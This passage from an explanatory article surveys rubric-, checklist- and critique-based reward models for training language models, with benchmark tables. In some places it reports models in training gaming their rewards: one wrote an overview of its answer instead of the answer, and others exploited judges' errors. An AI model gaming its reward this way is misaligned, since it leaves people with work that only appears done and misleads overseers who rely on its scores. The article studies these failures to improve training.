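| Answers | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6% | 85.0% |
| Edited with comments | 64.4% | 86.4% |
| Edited without comments | 67.4% | 84.5% |
| Edited with comments, after reinforcement learning | 62.8% | 87.0% |

Comments helped only on Arena-Hard, which has more difficult prompts. They added 1.9 points there, and each score has an uncertainty of about 1.5 points. On AlpacaEval, a model trained to edit without comments did better.

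Using more computation on each prompt gave larger gains. When the system wrote eight drafts, revised each and used a reward model to pick one, it scored 91.0% on Arena-Hard. Picking the best of 16 unrevised drafts, which generates about as much text, scored 88.5%. In a small test, people judged the revised answers better than the originals on 16 prompts, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

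Wang and colleagues also trained models to imitate about 22,000 revised answers. Llama 3.3's score on Arena-Hard rose from 62.4% to 88.8%. But the original drafts came from the Nemotron chatbot, which already scored 85.0%, so much of that gain probably came from imitating a stronger model. When Nemotron learned from revised versions of its own drafts, its score rose by 3.4 points.

### Reward models that write a critique first

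In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues used the same comparisons to train both Bradley-Terry reward models and generative reward models, which write a critique before they score. They tested the models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which mostly measure whether a model can tell correct responses from incorrect ones. In RM-Bench, an incorrect response may differ from the correct one by a single word. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

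| Test | Bradley-Terry | Critique first |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 73.6% | 73.7% |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 82.7% | 91.4% |
| RM-Bench, code | 66.1% | 75.0% |
| RM-Bench, safety | 91.4% | 90.6% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 78.5% | 82.7% |
| JudgeBench, overall | 68.9% | 75.1% |

On RM-Bench, the whole advantage came from mathematics and code, which suggests that writing a critique helps mainly when a judge can work out the right answer. Some of the improvement may also come from the critique writer's existing skill at reasoning. It began as a 49-billion-parameter model that already reasoned before answering, while the Bradley-Terry model began as Llama 3.3, which the team had tried and failed to turn into a critique writer.

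The gap was smaller when the team trained each kind on the subset of the data that suited it best. The best scores were 84.2% and 82.4% on RM-Bench, and 75.1% and 73.7% on JudgeBench. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques raised the best results to 85.5% on RM-Bench and 78.6% on JudgeBench. Even a single critique takes more than 100 times as much computation as a Bradley-Terry score. This is a serious drawback in reinforcement learning, where the reward model has to score every response the language model writes.

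The labels are still comparisons, so they can show whether a critique picked the better response, but not whether its reasons were right. A critique that praises the wrong paragraph of the better response would get the same credit as an accurate one. Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* treats rubrics as a special case of this approach, because a model that reasons before scoring can apply criteria that nobody has written down. But people can inspect and correct written criteria before training.

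### How a rubric becomes a reward

Experts can write the criteria. Physicians wrote those in HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, and *Rubric-Based Benchmarking and Reinforcement Learning for Advancing LLM Instruction Following* (2025), from Meta, introduced more than 1,600 prompts with expert-curated rubrics. Expert work is expensive, so developers more often ask a language model to write a rubric for each prompt, sometimes from a reference answer. A program can check criteria such as a word limit, and a judge model checks the rest.

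Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine the verdicts into a weighted average:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however many criteria a prompt has.

One of their example questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer is to start with about 150 milliequivalents (mEq) of a calculated total of 780. The rubric has seven criteria, each with a number and a label such as "essential" or "optional". In the experiments, the labels determined the weights. The table applies four of the criteria to two invented responses. Response A gives the right dose with little explanation, and B explains the problem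 well but recommends 500 mEq.

| Criterion | Weight from label | Weight from number | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Explains what the patient's base deficit means | 0.3 | 2 | No | Yes |
| **Reward from labels** | | | **0.67** | **0.67** |
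| **Reward from numbers** | | | **0.63** | **0.69** |

The two responses tie with the weights from the labels, and B wins with the weights from the numbers, even though B recommends more than three times the right dose. A weighted average lets good explanations make up for a dangerous error. A developer could prevent this by giving no reward to any response that fails an essential criterion, but a good response would then lose its whole reward if the judge wrongly failed it on one of them.

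The training algorithm can also make a small difference in rubric scores on one prompt count as much as a large difference on another. Gunjal and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares their rewards. In its standard form, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If half the responses score 0.63 and half 0.67, their adjusted rewards are −1 and +1, the same as if half had scored 0 and half 1.

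### Rubrics compared with plain ratings

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. Except in the first row, the table shows different ways of calculating the reward:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
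| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Showing a reference answer to a judge that gave plain ratings raised the score by 7.8 points, and using the answer to write a rubric added another 4.2. Human-written rubrics did no better than model-generated ones, at least when the model could see a good answer.

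In the main experiments, having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall rating worked better than using the weighted average. All three rubric rows of the table use this overall rating. In a separate test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. A longer list of criteria seems to have helped more than the weights did.

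HealthBench favours training with rubrics because it also grades responses with rubrics. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, is a more independent test. Training with rubrics improved accuracy on it by up to 7% relative to training with plain ratings, compared with an improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench. Gunjal and colleagues did not test training with a reward model learned from comparisons, so their results do not show that rubrics are better than pairwise data.

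### Checklists compared with reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. To write a checklist, they generated responses of varying quality to an instruction, then prompted a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to list all the ways a response could fail and weight each requirement from 0 to 100. They did this for 130,000 instructions from real conversations.

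The same Qwen model, acting as judge, scored each response 25 times from 0 to 100 on each requirement, and the team averaged the scores. If a program could check the requirement exactly, they averaged its result with the judge's score. They then compared two responses to each instruction by their weighted scores, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one requirement, and trained a smaller Qwen model on them with DPO. The alternatives to checklist scoring were two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist.

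| Training signal | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1% | 71.4% | 51.3% | 33.5% |
| Skywork | 82.0% | 69.5% | 55.1% | 44.8% |
| ArmoRM | 83.5% | 70.4% | 50.8% | 37.6% |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1% | 70.3% | 51.0% | 28.8% |
| Checklist | 84.1% | 75.3% | 54.6% | 36.2% |

Checklists did best on InFoBench and FollowBench, which measure how well a model meets detailed requirements. Skywork did better than checklists on the other two benchmarks, which use more general requests. Its lead on AlpacaEval shrank after the correction for length, but it still scored 41.5% to 37.1%. So the paper's title is true of following detailed instructions, but not of chat in general.

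The comparison with the same judge is the most informative, because it changes little except the checklist (and the programs that help to check it). Asking specific questions raised the FollowBench score by five points. The checklists were worse than the reward models at predicting preferences on most of RewardBench, especially on safety, where they picked the better response 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. Viswanathan and colleagues say their method is not a substitute for safety training. Grading the responses was also slow, taking about four days on eight high-end graphics processors.

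### Yes-or-no criteria from human comments

Developers can also take criteria from comments that annotators have already written. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, had a language model extract principles such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information" from HelpSteer3's comments and note whether each response satisfied them. The model had to quote the passage that supported each verdict. The team kept a principle only if all three annotators had mentioned something similar, which reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and their majority verdict matched the extracted one in 88.9% of cases.

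Requiring annotators to agree filters out personal quirks, but it also filters out anything only one person noticed. If only one of three annotators catches a wrong dose, the filter discards that criticism.

The reward model reads a prompt, a response and a principle, and predicts "yes" or "no". Its reward is

$$r = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%, the reward is 2.2. A reward of zero means both answers are equally likely, so each score can be interpreted on its own, unlike a Bradley-Terry score.

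Wang and colleagues compared this model with a Bradley-Terry model that had the same starting point and learned from preferences between the same responses. For the tests, they supplied a suitable principle for each category of question. The last column shows what happened when they always asked about accuracy instead:

| Test | Bradley-Terry | Suitable principle | Accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|
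| RM-Bench, better response has the more elaborate style | 89.2% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| RM-Bench, worse response has the more elaborate style | 64.2% | 80.5% | 79.6% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 78.5% | 83.6% | 81.9% |
| JudgeBench, overall | 68.9% | 76.3% | 70.9% |

When the worse response was longer or more heavily formatted, the Bradley-Terry model often preferred it. A model asked a specific question did so much less often, which is good evidence that explicit criteria help to separate accuracy from length. The evidence for a gain on JudgeBench is weaker, because the gain fell from 7.4 points to 2.0 when the researchers stopped choosing the principle to suit the question.

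The team then used the principles to train the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. Its score on a harder version of Arena-Hard rose from 44.0% to 55.6%, compared with 47.5% after training with the Bradley-Terry model. But they used a version of the yes-or-no model that reasoned before answering, so the result combines the benefits of principles and reasoning.

Work in 2026 has combined rubrics with verifiable rewards, which a program assigns by checking the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which using verifiable rewards for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics for mathematics that penalize faulty reasoning, which a check of the final answer alone would miss.

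### Missing criteria and mistaken judges

A response loses no reward for failing a criterion that nobody has written. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that open-ended tasks have so many relevant criteria, many of them implicit, that checking them all would be too much work. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adds that generated rubrics include redundant or misguided criteria. Its method breaks broad criteria into narrower ones and filters out the bad ones.

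*Rubrics as Rewards* contains an example of a misguided criterion. A chemistry question asks how "immulcifiers", probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The generated rubric repeats the word and assigns a weight of 4 to explaining immulcifiers. No criterion rewards a response for pointing out the mistake.

Looking at real failures helps find missing criteria. When Viswanathan and colleagues wrote checklists from the instruction alone, the FollowBench score was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% when they also used sample responses. *EvoRS* (2026) describes repeatedly auditing and revising a rubric until its criteria are stable and do not overlap. But new failures can appear during training, as the language model learns to write responses that no earlier model would have written.

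In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, the model sometimes wrote an overview of the response it was supposed to give, which apparently met enough of the requirements to earn a good score. They added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly. Written criteria have an advantage here, because the developers could fix the problem with one sentence instead of thousands of new comparisons, although they had to notice it first.

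Judges also make mistakes when the criteria are clear. In one of the checklist paper's examples, the task was to translate a greeting into Spanish, and one response was a string of fragments in several languages. The judge without a checklist gave it 100 out of 100, and a program that checked whether the text was in Spanish also gave it full marks. Only the judge with the checklist gave it zero. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics help weaker judges most, presumably because narrow questions are easier to answer.

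More reasoning does not always make a judge more reliable. Wang and colleagues tested their yes-or-no models on 487 pairs that differed in qualities such as clarity, repetition and relevance. The version that answered immediately was right 91.6% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model 89.5%, and the version that reasoned first 83.8%. The team suspects that models trained to reason about mathematics and code pay too much attention to correctness. According to Aigazine, researchers at Meta and Yale found that when judges reason, models in training exploit errors less but still do so.

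Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, propose going back to people when this happens. They train against a model that stands in for the experts and stop once further training starts to exploit the stand-in's errors. They then collect new written feedback from experts on a small number of current responses, update the stand-in and continue. The experts can therefore spend their time on failures that the latest model produces.

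Rubrics have not replaced comparisons either. Viswanathan and colleagues converted their checklist scores into pairs for DPO. Gunjal and colleagues tested their judges on about 3,000 pairs, each consisting of an answer that practitioners had approved and a deliberately altered version. Those pairs are more informative than ordinary preference data because the researchers knew what they had changed. But passing such a test shows only that a judge can detect the kinds of fault the researchers chose to introduce.

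### Meta's rubrics for expert writing

Meta's researchers tested rubrics on writing, where it is especially hard to list what makes a response good. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports the results, which Meta published in September 2026. The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Two leading models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, both wrote and judged. The judges preferred the AI-written section to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

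The preference was even stronger with a standard rubric, for which GPT-5.6 wrote criteria for each task. The AI-written section scored higher than the original every time. According to Meta, this happened because the criteria rewarded broad coverage and smooth prose, and penalized deliberate omissions. A language model trained on such a rubric would learn to write more of what readers call "AI slop".

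The team's remedy, which *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes, starts from the assumption that experts write better than current models. It revises the way a model generates rubrics so as to maximize the gap

$$\text{score}(\text{expert's text}) - \text{score}(\text{model's text})$$

and then uses the new rubrics for reinforcement learning. In a preliminary test on papers that the team had held out, this gap rose from −4.2 to +2.76 over seven rounds of revision.

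The data are still pairs, but no annotator chooses between the texts, and the expert's text is assumed to be better in every pair. The method therefore has the same weakness as any dataset that takes its chosen and rejected responses from different sources. A criterion can widen the gap because it identifies good writing, or only because it identifies human writing. Testing on new papers does not show which explanation is right, because a superficial sign of human authorship would widen the gap there too.

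Meta trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with these rubrics and scored it on a scale where human writing gets 10. On paper sections, the model scored 9.6 under the least favourable of three learned rubrics. On stories, its score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, while the next-best model scored 6.8. On Wikipedia articles, its score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9. The researchers acknowledge that the learned rubrics may favour their model.

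People made only 38 judgements of the results, without knowing which model had written each text. The researchers compared sections written for their own papers and preferred the trained model to the same model before training 16 times out of 18. Readers of stories preferred the trained model 19 times out of 20. Neither result is likely to be chance. But none of the judgements compared the trained model with an expert, so they do not show whether the scores close to 10 reflect writing of expert quality, or whether the original judges were wrong to prefer the AI-written sections.

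In a direct test, researchers outside Meta would compare the original sections with the AI-written ones without knowing which is which. The test would need many readers, because people can disagree widely about the quality of writing. *SlopBench* (2026) cites a study in which people labelled texts as slop or not, and agreement between pairs of labellers ranged from −0.15 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
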